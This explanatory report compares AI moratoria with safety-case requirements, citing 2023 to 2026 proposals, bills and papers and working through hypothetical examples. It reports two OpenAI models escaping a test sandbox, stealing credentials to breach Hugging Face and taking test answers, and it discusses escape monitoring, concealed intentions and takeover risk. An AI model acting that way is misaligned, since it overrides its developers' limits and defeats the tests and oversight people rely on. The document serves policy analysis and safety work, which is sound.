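# Blanket moratoria and safety-case requirements as ways to pause advanced AI development

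## What the two policies are

Blanket moratoria and safety-case requirements are two policies for pausing the development of advanced artificial intelligence. A blanket moratorium is a temporary or indefinite ban on all AI development above a stated threshold, whatever safety evidence a developer has. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Under a safety-case requirement, a developer may not train, use or release a system until a regulator or an independent body has accepted its safety case. Either policy can stop a project, but only the safety-case requirement lets the developer resume by showing that the system is safe enough.

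Neither idea is new. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain first formally introduced the safety case in 1965, for its nuclear industry. The best-known call for an AI moratorium is a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months.

### Frontier models, compute and catastrophic risk

Both policies are meant for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train such a model by using chips to process enormous quantities of data over weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The chips and their running time are called compute. Frontier work needs a great deal of compute, and the chips come from a very specific supply chain. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this gives governments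 leverage. Many proposals for restraint therefore focus on compute.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. People who want to hold development back mostly worry about two catastrophic dangers. One is misuse, where somebody deliberately uses a model to cause mass harm, for instance by building a biological weapon. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build such weapons. The other danger is loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

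In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed a concrete example of the second danger. As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, another AI company, and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the incident is evidence of how models can behave, but only indirect evidence about catastrophe. An August 2026 report by the think tank IFP found the larger risks hard to evaluate on existing evidence, but plausible enough to justify preparing for them.

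### Four choices

A rule to restrain AI development has to specify what it covers, what it allows by default, what ends the restriction, and who decides.

| Choice | Blanket moratorium | Safety-case requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All development above a line, set for example in compute or capability | Each system, at each stage the rule names (training, internal use, release) |
| Default | No development above the line | No step forward without an accepted safety case |
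| What ends the restriction | A date, a repeal, or a condition that frees everyone at once | Acceptance of the developer's own case |
| Who decides | Lawmakers or treaty members; inspectors only check the line | The assessor, case by case |

Coverage need not separate the two policies at all, since a legislature could write the same compute threshold into either.

A safety-case requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer. In much of the economy, a firm may go ahead unless somebody shows that its product is dangerous. In high-risk industries with mature risk management, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024), the developer or manufacturer has to show that its activities keep risk below an acceptable level. *Taking control* (2023) contains a version of this rule for AI, which prohibits development above a compute threshold unless the developer offers affirmative evidence of safety.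 The same paper criticises company safety policies that rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, arguing that they let a developer keep building larger models until the danger is already there. If nobody knows whether a planned model would be dangerous, a policy based on such tests lets the work continue, while a safety-case requirement stops it. A moratorium also stops it, whatever evidence of safety the developer offers.

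How much judgement a policy needs depends on who decides. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a forecasting group's set of proposals, includes both a temporary pause and a limit on risk based on safety cases. For the pause, the government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, so an auditor would mainly have to check how the chips are used. For the risk limit, several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate how much risk of catastrophe a company will create over a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The group thinks the risk limit is the better rule if competent people run it, and treats the pause as a stopgap. It also considers the risk limit slower to prepare and, because it rests on subjective estimates, easier for a malicious or incompetent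 government to spoil.

### A difference of degree

Many calls for a moratorium include a condition for ending it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. The statement describes a moratorium with a safety test inside it, but the test is loose because the statement doesn't specify who would declare the consensus or what evidence would establish it.

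A 2023 online debate about pausing AI produced a proposal that combines the two policies more closely, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* calls a "regulatory pause". David Manheim, a participant, suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would examine each new frontier model for signs of danger. Governments could halt frontier work until that agency existed, then replace the moratorium with something close to a safety-case requirement.

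A safety-case requirement can also become a de facto moratorium. It forbids development until the developer passes the test, so if no developer can pass, development halts without a law ordering it to. This is a realistic possibility. *Taking control*, the paper that proposes the compute threshold, concedes that AI experts do not in practice know how to show affirmative safety. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to regulators so strict that the activity they oversaw nearly stopped, as nuclear plant construction did for several decades.

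How much a safety-case requirement differs from a moratorium depends heavily on the standard of proof. If the standard were a formal proof or near-total agreement among experts, the two would be hard to tell apart. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops dangerous work, from "green-lighting", which approves work that has met the standard. He wants both to apply at each new level of capability, in place of a single long pause after which the race resumes. Within a country, he thinks it reasonable to bar a company from proceeding unless a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. But he warns against demanding formal proof or near-total agreement, because the world runs other risks while it waits, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and safe advanced AI might reduce them.

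A moratorium ends for all developers at once, so better safety evidence gives a developer no advantage while the ban lasts. Under a safety-case requirement, as long as the standard can be met, a developer with good evidence can go ahead while a careless competitor waits. According to AI Futures Project, companies would therefore have reason to adopt safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower their assessed risk.

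### One training run under three regimes

Corvane, a hypothetical company, sells a frontier model and wants to train a successor. It plans a 90-day run on 200,000 chips. If each chip does about 6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will take roughly 10²⁷ operations.

With no rule in force, Corvane starts training as soon as its chips are free. It may test the model for dangerous abilities during training, and it may have published a framework saying what it will do if the tests go badly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary. Suppose a test in the second month shows the model giving useful help with a dangerous pathogen. Corvane's managers decide whether to stop, knowing that their competitors will carry on. An outsider who wants the run halted has to show the danger,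 probably without access to the model. If the run continues, it ends in month three, and Corvane can then put the model on sale at any time.

Now suppose a law bans all training runs above 10²⁶ operations for eighteen months. Corvane's run is ten times over the limit, so it is banned however good the company's safety record is, and there is no regulator Corvane could apply to for approval. The company may still sell its current model, train smaller ones and study how to make the next one safe, while inspectors check that no banned run is under way. In month nineteen, Corvane and all its competitors may begin their runs, whether or not anyone has learned how to make a model of that size safe. If the law lasts until there is scientific consensus on safety, Corvane cannot know when the ban will end. It can publish research that helps a consensus form, but it cannot get permission for itself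 alone.

Under a safety-case requirement, Corvane must submit a safety case to the assessor before it trains a new model. It might claim that the model will not give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon and cannot get out of the data centre during training. It supports these claims with tests on its current model and on small trial versions of the new one, and with a plan for what staff will do if the new model is more capable than forecast. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must ultimately argue that the system is safe enough and must specify the conditions under which that argument holds, so a record of having run the usual tests is not enough.

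In month two the assessor sends the case back because Corvane ran its containment tests on a much weaker model. The company tightens its monitoring, devises harder tests and wins acceptance at the end of month five. It trains until the end of month eight, then needs a second acceptance before release because the first covered only training inside its own data centre. A competitor with worse evidence is still waiting for acceptance. If the assessor had found nobody's evidence good enough, Corvane would be waiting too, and it would still not be allowed to begin training in month nineteen, when the fixed-term moratorium would have expired.

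### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led the early campaign for a slowdown. Senior people inside the AI companies joined it during 2026, after a series of disclosures that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. That figure is relevant to a long-standing worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, perhaps faster than people can follow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging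 Face break-in on 21 July.

A week later, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately delaying, by any method, when developers build AI of a given capability, so a moratorium and a safety-case requirement can both be forms of it. The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and more than 1,300 by IFP's August report. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need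 to slow frontier development deliberately.

The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now or choose between the two policies. One OpenAI signatory wrote that they opposed stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. thezvi quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that put signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though they included many of the most senior researchers. IFP called the term "pacing" vague and proposed a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and past a set threshold, companies would have incentives to move people and compute into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely.

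Meanwhile, the US government was already holding back individual models. Nolan describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials judged its capabilities similar. The administration did this with few rules and little transparency, so developers had neither a clear prohibition, as under a moratorium, nor a stated test to meet, as under a safety-case requirement.

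In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The second was that a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might within six to twelve months be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

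His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he still called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. The September plan is closer to a safety-case requirement than to a moratorium, since companies would take the time they need to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had. But in the first step, the only one Anthropic committed to at the time, the evaluators would verify, report and help assess, without the power to refuse a training run.

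Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

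## How a moratorium on AI development works

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which training runs will produce a dangerous model, so a moratorium has to ban something that inspectors can recognise. Lawmakers can limit the compute that goes into a training run, forbid models above a stated capability, halt the construction of data centres, or restrict what companies do with the chips they already own. This choice mostly determines how much AI development the moratorium stops. Lawmakers must also decide how long the ban lasts and what ends it.

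| Proposal | What it stops | What stays legal | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Existing models, smaller training runs, safety research | At least six months | The labs' decision to resume |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | All AI short of it | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
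| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Training and selling models in existing centres | Indefinitely | New federal laws that expressly end the ban |
| Maine's LD 307, 2026 | Permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more | Smaller centres, and all AI work in existing ones | Until 1 November 2027 | The date |
| AI Futures Project's stopgap, 2026 | Using a frontier company's compute for anything except outside customers | Selling existing models | Until a better rule is ready | A rule that lets training resume |

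### The 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said that most researchers considered the total computation used in a training run a good proxy for a system's power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above a computation threshold, though the institute did not propose a number.

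The pause would have affected only a few developers, and only their largest runs. During it, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not say what should happen if the protocols weren't finished after six months. The institute conceded that its wider reforms, which included new regulators and a system for tracking large pools of compute, would take longer than six months. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicted that people would disagree as the deadline approached over whether to extend the pause, lift it or adopt different rules. Companies would find it very hard to plan their hiring and research in the meantime.

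More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, but the labs did not pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop them, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". A government moratorium was not a ready alternative in the United States because, according to Brookings, no federal or state body had clear legal authority to order one.

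### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's October 2025 statement based the ban on what a model can do, regardless of the size of its training run. Taken literally, the ban would stop very little of today's AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) described the signatories as favouring controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt also wanted to let beneficial applications flourish and regulate only the most powerful models. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it asks only for adequate safety measures.

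Enforcing the prohibition could stop far more than the statement's wording suggests. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to show how enforcement might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is a thousandth of the run that Corvane, the hypothetical company, was planning, and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in early 2025. People could keep using R1, but training another model on that scale would be illegal.

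The treaty might last for decades. The conditions for lifting it could include a field of safety research with years of demonstrated success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions are more specific than the statement's "broad scientific consensus", but Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

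The Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015 signatories to its statement on superintelligence. In a US poll published with the statement, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make this idea law. No government backs the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, who accept that the political will for one does not yet exist.

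### The 2026 data-centre moratoria

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors in June (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would stop work on new AI data centres, including those already under construction, and forbid upgrades to existing ones. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

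None of this would stop a company from training a model. If Corvane already had its 200,000 chips installed, it could begin its run the day the bill became law, and it could move chips from customer service to training at any time. It would have trouble training the next model, because it could not build a bigger site. It might not be able to replace old chips with newer ones either, since the bill does not define "upgrading". The moratorium would therefore slow frontier development but not stop it, and the slowdown would grow with each year the moratorium lasted.

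To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. That condition alone would make the moratorium similar to a safety-case requirement, but the laws must also prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, give local communities a veto over new data centres and stop those centres from raising electricity bills. Even a perfect system for judging safety would therefore not be enough to lift the ban. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

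Maine came much closer to passing a moratorium. Its legislature approved LD 307, which would have frozen state and municipal permits for large data centres while a 13-member council studied where they should go. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. In a letter from the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026), she called a moratorium appropriate and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data centre at a closed mill in Jay. Its developers expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

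*Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026) reported that Senator Nicole Grohoski had resubmitted the moratorium after the veto, for the legislature that took office in December, and that at least eight Maine towns had adopted their own restrictions. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that it would last up to a year while officials wrote rules to protect the environment and the electricity grid. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that it covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, and that fourteen state legislatures had bills to restrict data centres.

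The state measures concern electricity, water and land, and they do not limit what an AI model may do. A developer that cannot build data centers in New York can build them in another state, so the measures probably have little effect on the pace of frontier AI. But they show that a moratorium can win political support when voters can see what it stops.

### Spending all compute on customers

The AI Futures Project's stopgap would leave every data centre running but require frontier companies to idle any chips they did not need to serve outside customers. This would stop more frontier work than the other proposals because it rules out training runs of any size, experiments, and the use of AI agents in the companies' own research. Customers would keep their existing products, and the companies would keep earning money from them.

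Companies could still make some progress. Their human researchers could find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company might generate training data to use after the pause, or get a customer to generate it and sell it back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. It would prefer to have auditors with the same access as a privileged employee check compliance, though it thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough.

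The rule would also halt safety research that needs compute. The group would like to allow such research, but expects regulators to struggle to distinguish it from capabilities work, since most projects probably involve both. Under one of the more flexible rules that could replace the full ban, companies would, for example, use 70% of their compute to serve customers, 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, and 5% to improve their models.

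The stopgap is still a proposal, and the group calls its ideas tentative. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but they are confident that it should start once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030.

### The case for a moratorium

A moratorium is attractive largely because officials can enforce it without judging whether a particular model is dangerous. They need to know how many operations a training run used, whether a building is under construction, or whether a set of chips is serving customers. The AI Futures Project would rather limit risk directly, but it expects AI companies to press risk assessors to find their models safe, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand that pressure. A company has less room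 to argue about what its chips are doing. It could still bribe officials to ignore a forbidden run, but the group thinks such corruption would be easier to catch than a biased risk estimate, because nobody can prove bias in an assessor's judgement.

A compute rule also binds every frontier company equally, so a government cannot use it to punish a company it dislikes. The companies might welcome this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute believed that the labs wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

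Scher and colleagues add that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, governments must control everyone who runs the model, as well as training. Because researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, Scher and colleagues would rather set a low limit early than find the right limit only after someone has exceeded it.

These arguments are strong, but lawmakers still have to estimate risk when they choose a moratorium's threshold, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Equal treatment is also politically hard to maintain. Mills broadly supported a moratorium but vetoed it for the sake of one project with strong local backing, and other towns expecting a data centre could make the same case.

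### Where to draw the line

In 2023 Brookings asked what size of AI system a moratorium would cover, how anyone would measure it, and who would do the measuring. It also asked whether the moratorium would cover techniques that make powerful AI possible with less training. Each way of defining what a moratorium covers runs into some version of these problems.

Capability is closest to what people worry about, but it is hard to define. Hardin describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's introduction, quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A model could meet the first description well before the second. Developers also cannot test a model's capabilities until they have at least partly trained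 it, which may be too late.

Electrical power is much easier to measure. The U.S. Senate bill covers sites above 20 megawatts if they have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work. It counts connected sites under one owner as a single site, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a data centre into small adjoining buildings. But the bill also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. And as chips become more efficient, a company can do more computation with the same 20 megawatts.

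With a limit on training compute, a developer knows before starting a run whether it is legal. But the limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Corvane's planned run was ten times the limit of 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, Corvane could get the same capability from about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations by the end of the eighteen-month ban. If the ban lasted a little over two years, the company could train an equally capable model legally.

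Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common AI chip) outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. The government could lower the limit every year, but this would soon become impractical. Dividing the limit by three each year would bring it below one H100 after three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

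Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. They acknowledge that this is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a compute limit last. Treaty members would ban work on better algorithms for general-purpose AI, while allowing safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues are also concerned about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

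The problem gets worse the longer the moratorium lasts. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about 42% in six months, and lawmakers could allow for this by setting a lower limit at the start. Over decades, they would have to police research or the limit would become meaningless. The AI Futures Project's stopgap avoids part of the problem because it bans all training runs by covered companies, regardless of size. Officials would still have to decide which companies to cover, and better algorithms would put more companies within reach of the frontier.

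### Whether a pause would end

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), worried that a temporary pause would become permanent. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Some moratoria have been short, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, which the Future of Life Institute cites as a precedent for its proposal. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty ban in 1963. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

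Barnett expected an AI pause to go the same way because nobody knew how to prove that a new system was safe. The main fear was an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, and he doubted companies could rule this out in six months, or perhaps even in decades. Unused compute would pile up during the pause, making a restart look more dangerous the longer people waited. The pause would also become harder to maintain as training got cheaper. He estimated that 10²⁴ operations, which might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, already cost only about $1 million. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

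David Manheim described a different kind of moratorium, which would leave current systems in use and let researchers continue to study them and work on safety. Regulators would sort future models into those they ban, those that need approval and those that anyone may deploy. Bans on dangerous types would have no end date, but experts could relax them for particular kinds of system as they agreed that those were safe enough. In the comments under Barnett's essay, Manheim compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing the laboratory work that leads to better power plants. He also argued that governments needed to build a "stop button" early, because it would be too late to build one once they needed it.

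Barnett replied that he did not object to rules against dangerous AI, if people knew how to write them. But a moratorium normally means nobody builds the technology until the ban ends, and tens of thousands of people had signed a letter asking for one.

Manheim's version addresses the fear of a total ban, but it loses much of the simplicity that makes a moratorium attractive, because someone has to examine the evidence for each type of system, as under a safety-case requirement. The restrictions could still be permanent. Manheim wanted them to remain, forever if necessary, on any type of system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe", and Barnett argued that advanced AI might never meet such a standard.

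Barnett's prediction of a police state is less convincing. Another commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. If so, a pause that became very burdensome to enforce would be more likely to collapse than to last forever. Barnett also thought the arguments for an AI catastrophe were too abstract to justify such a long delay, and pointed to how well GPT-4 behaved. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided a real example of AI systems acting against their developer's wishes, which weakens that part of his case.

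A moratorium's ending conditions can make an indefinite pause more or less likely. Maine's moratorium would lapse on 1 November 2027 unless the legislature renewed it, while the one in the Sanders bill would last until Congress had passed laws on product approval, jobs, electricity prices and several other matters. If legislators could not agree, Maine's moratorium would end and the federal one would continue. An expiry date can be extended, as Germany's was, but supporters of an extension have to win approval for it.

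## How a safety-case requirement works

To enforce a safety-case requirement, an assessor has to judge an argument about how an AI system will behave, sometimes before the system exists, whereas inspectors enforcing a moratorium count operations, chips or megawatts. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways already do this kind of work, and must approve an operator's safety case before they grant a licence.

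### Setting the risk threshold

The regulator first decides how much risk it will accept. *Affirmative safety* suggests a separate limit for each kind of harm. In its example table, a developer must keep the chance below 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, below 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions, and below 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives a different example, in which a system is too risky if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year.

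Both papers offer these numbers only as illustrations. A usable threshold needs a defined harm, a probability and a period, but the limits in *Affirmative safety* have no period. The period matters because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% over a decade.

Some industries use two risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such thresholds, an operator typically has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With only one threshold, a developer has no regulatory reason to reduce the risk further once it is below that threshold.

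AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on factors such as who wants to attack and how well defended the targets are. Many companies also measure marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model. If companies compare each new model with the latest one on the market, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk keeps rising. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline or setting an absolute limit on risk.

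The regulator also has to decide how to add up risks. A developer that only just met all eight limits in the *Affirmative safety* table would still have about a 1 in 450 chance of causing at least one of the harms. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies' own safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block a model.

### From a claim to evidence

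The developer then states a top-level claim that the system stays within the threshold under specified conditions. These conditions, called the scope, cover the system's design, its safeguards, who may use it and how long the case remains valid. In one sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the developer has to write a new case once further training has used more than a tenth of the original training compute.

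Next, the developer breaks the top-level claim into sub-claims that together imply it. There are four common strategies:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might try, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause serious harm but reliably does not.
- **Deference:** other AI systems have verified that it will not cause harm.

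An inability argument is the simplest, but it no longer holds once a model is capable enough to be dangerous. The developer then has to use one of the others.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the structure of a control argument in detail. Its top-level claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Three sub-claims support it. The first is that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. The second is that the risk from that route stays below the threshold as long as the company keeps its safeguards running and follows its procedures. The third is that the company will keep the safeguards running and effective.

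Each of these depends on smaller claims. To support the second, the company pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take. It then estimates how many potential attackers would give up when faced with that much work, and compares the risk with and without the assistant. This works only if the red team is at least as skilled as the novices it stands in for, and if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does with real users.

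The structure rests on evidence. *Affirmative safety* divides technical evidence into three kinds: how the model behaves in tests, what researchers can learn from its internal workings, and how the developer built it. In one proposed test of internal evidence, a developer might receive 100 models that behave identically, some of which would ignore instructions if they inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer would have to find those models by examining their internal workings. The paper also calls for operational evidence about the company, such as its protection against theft, emergency plans and safety culture. Nuclear inspectors already assess safety culture through site visits, staff interviews and reviews of past decisions.

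### The assessor's challenge

An assessor starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. It checks whether the sub-claims imply the top-level claim and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. It may also repeat some of the developer's tests. In some industries the regulator reviews the case and makes the decision, while in others an independent body reviews the case and passes on its findings.

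In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that outside challengers look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. For example, the developer may have chosen an unusually hard test to show that its model lacks some ability, or a key word may change meaning halfway through the argument. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it, including the top-level one, count as unsupported. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review which found that a missile defence system was at risk of launching by accident. Someone involved in the review attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

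The assessor can then allow the step, allow it with limits, or refuse it. It might limit a release to particular applications, for example, if the developer cannot make a convincing case for general use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) says a regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training of the model when the evidence for a release falls short. If the regulator is not satisfied that a planned training run is safe enough, the run should not go ahead.

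Approval also has to be revocable, because new ways around a safeguard may appear at any time. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps working after release and the company forecasts the risk one month ahead. If the forecast approaches the threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily to represent the time a company needs to react.

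### A small safety case

Suppose the hypothetical company Corvane has trained its new model and wants its own engineers to use it for six months. The regulator will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model copies itself to a computer outside the company's control during that time. The numbers here are invented.

Corvane's case has three sub-claims. There is at most a 5% chance that the model will make a serious attempt to escape. If it does, the monitoring system has a 2% chance of missing the attempt. If the monitoring system misses it, the barrier between Corvane's network and the internet has a 5% chance of failing. The model escapes only if all three things happen, so Corvane multiplies the probabilities:

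0.05 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

This is half the permitted risk, so the case passes if the assessor accepts every number.

| Version of the case | Model tries to escape | Monitor misses it | Barrier then fails | Overall risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane's submission | 5% | 2% | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | Pass |
| Weak monitor | 5% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 4,000 | Fail |
| Monitor and barrier share a flaw | 5% | 2% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | Fail |

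In the second version, the assessor's own red team gets past the monitor 10% of the time. The other sub-claims are as strong as before, but the overall risk is now two and a half times the limit. Corvane could improve the monitor or add another layer of protection.

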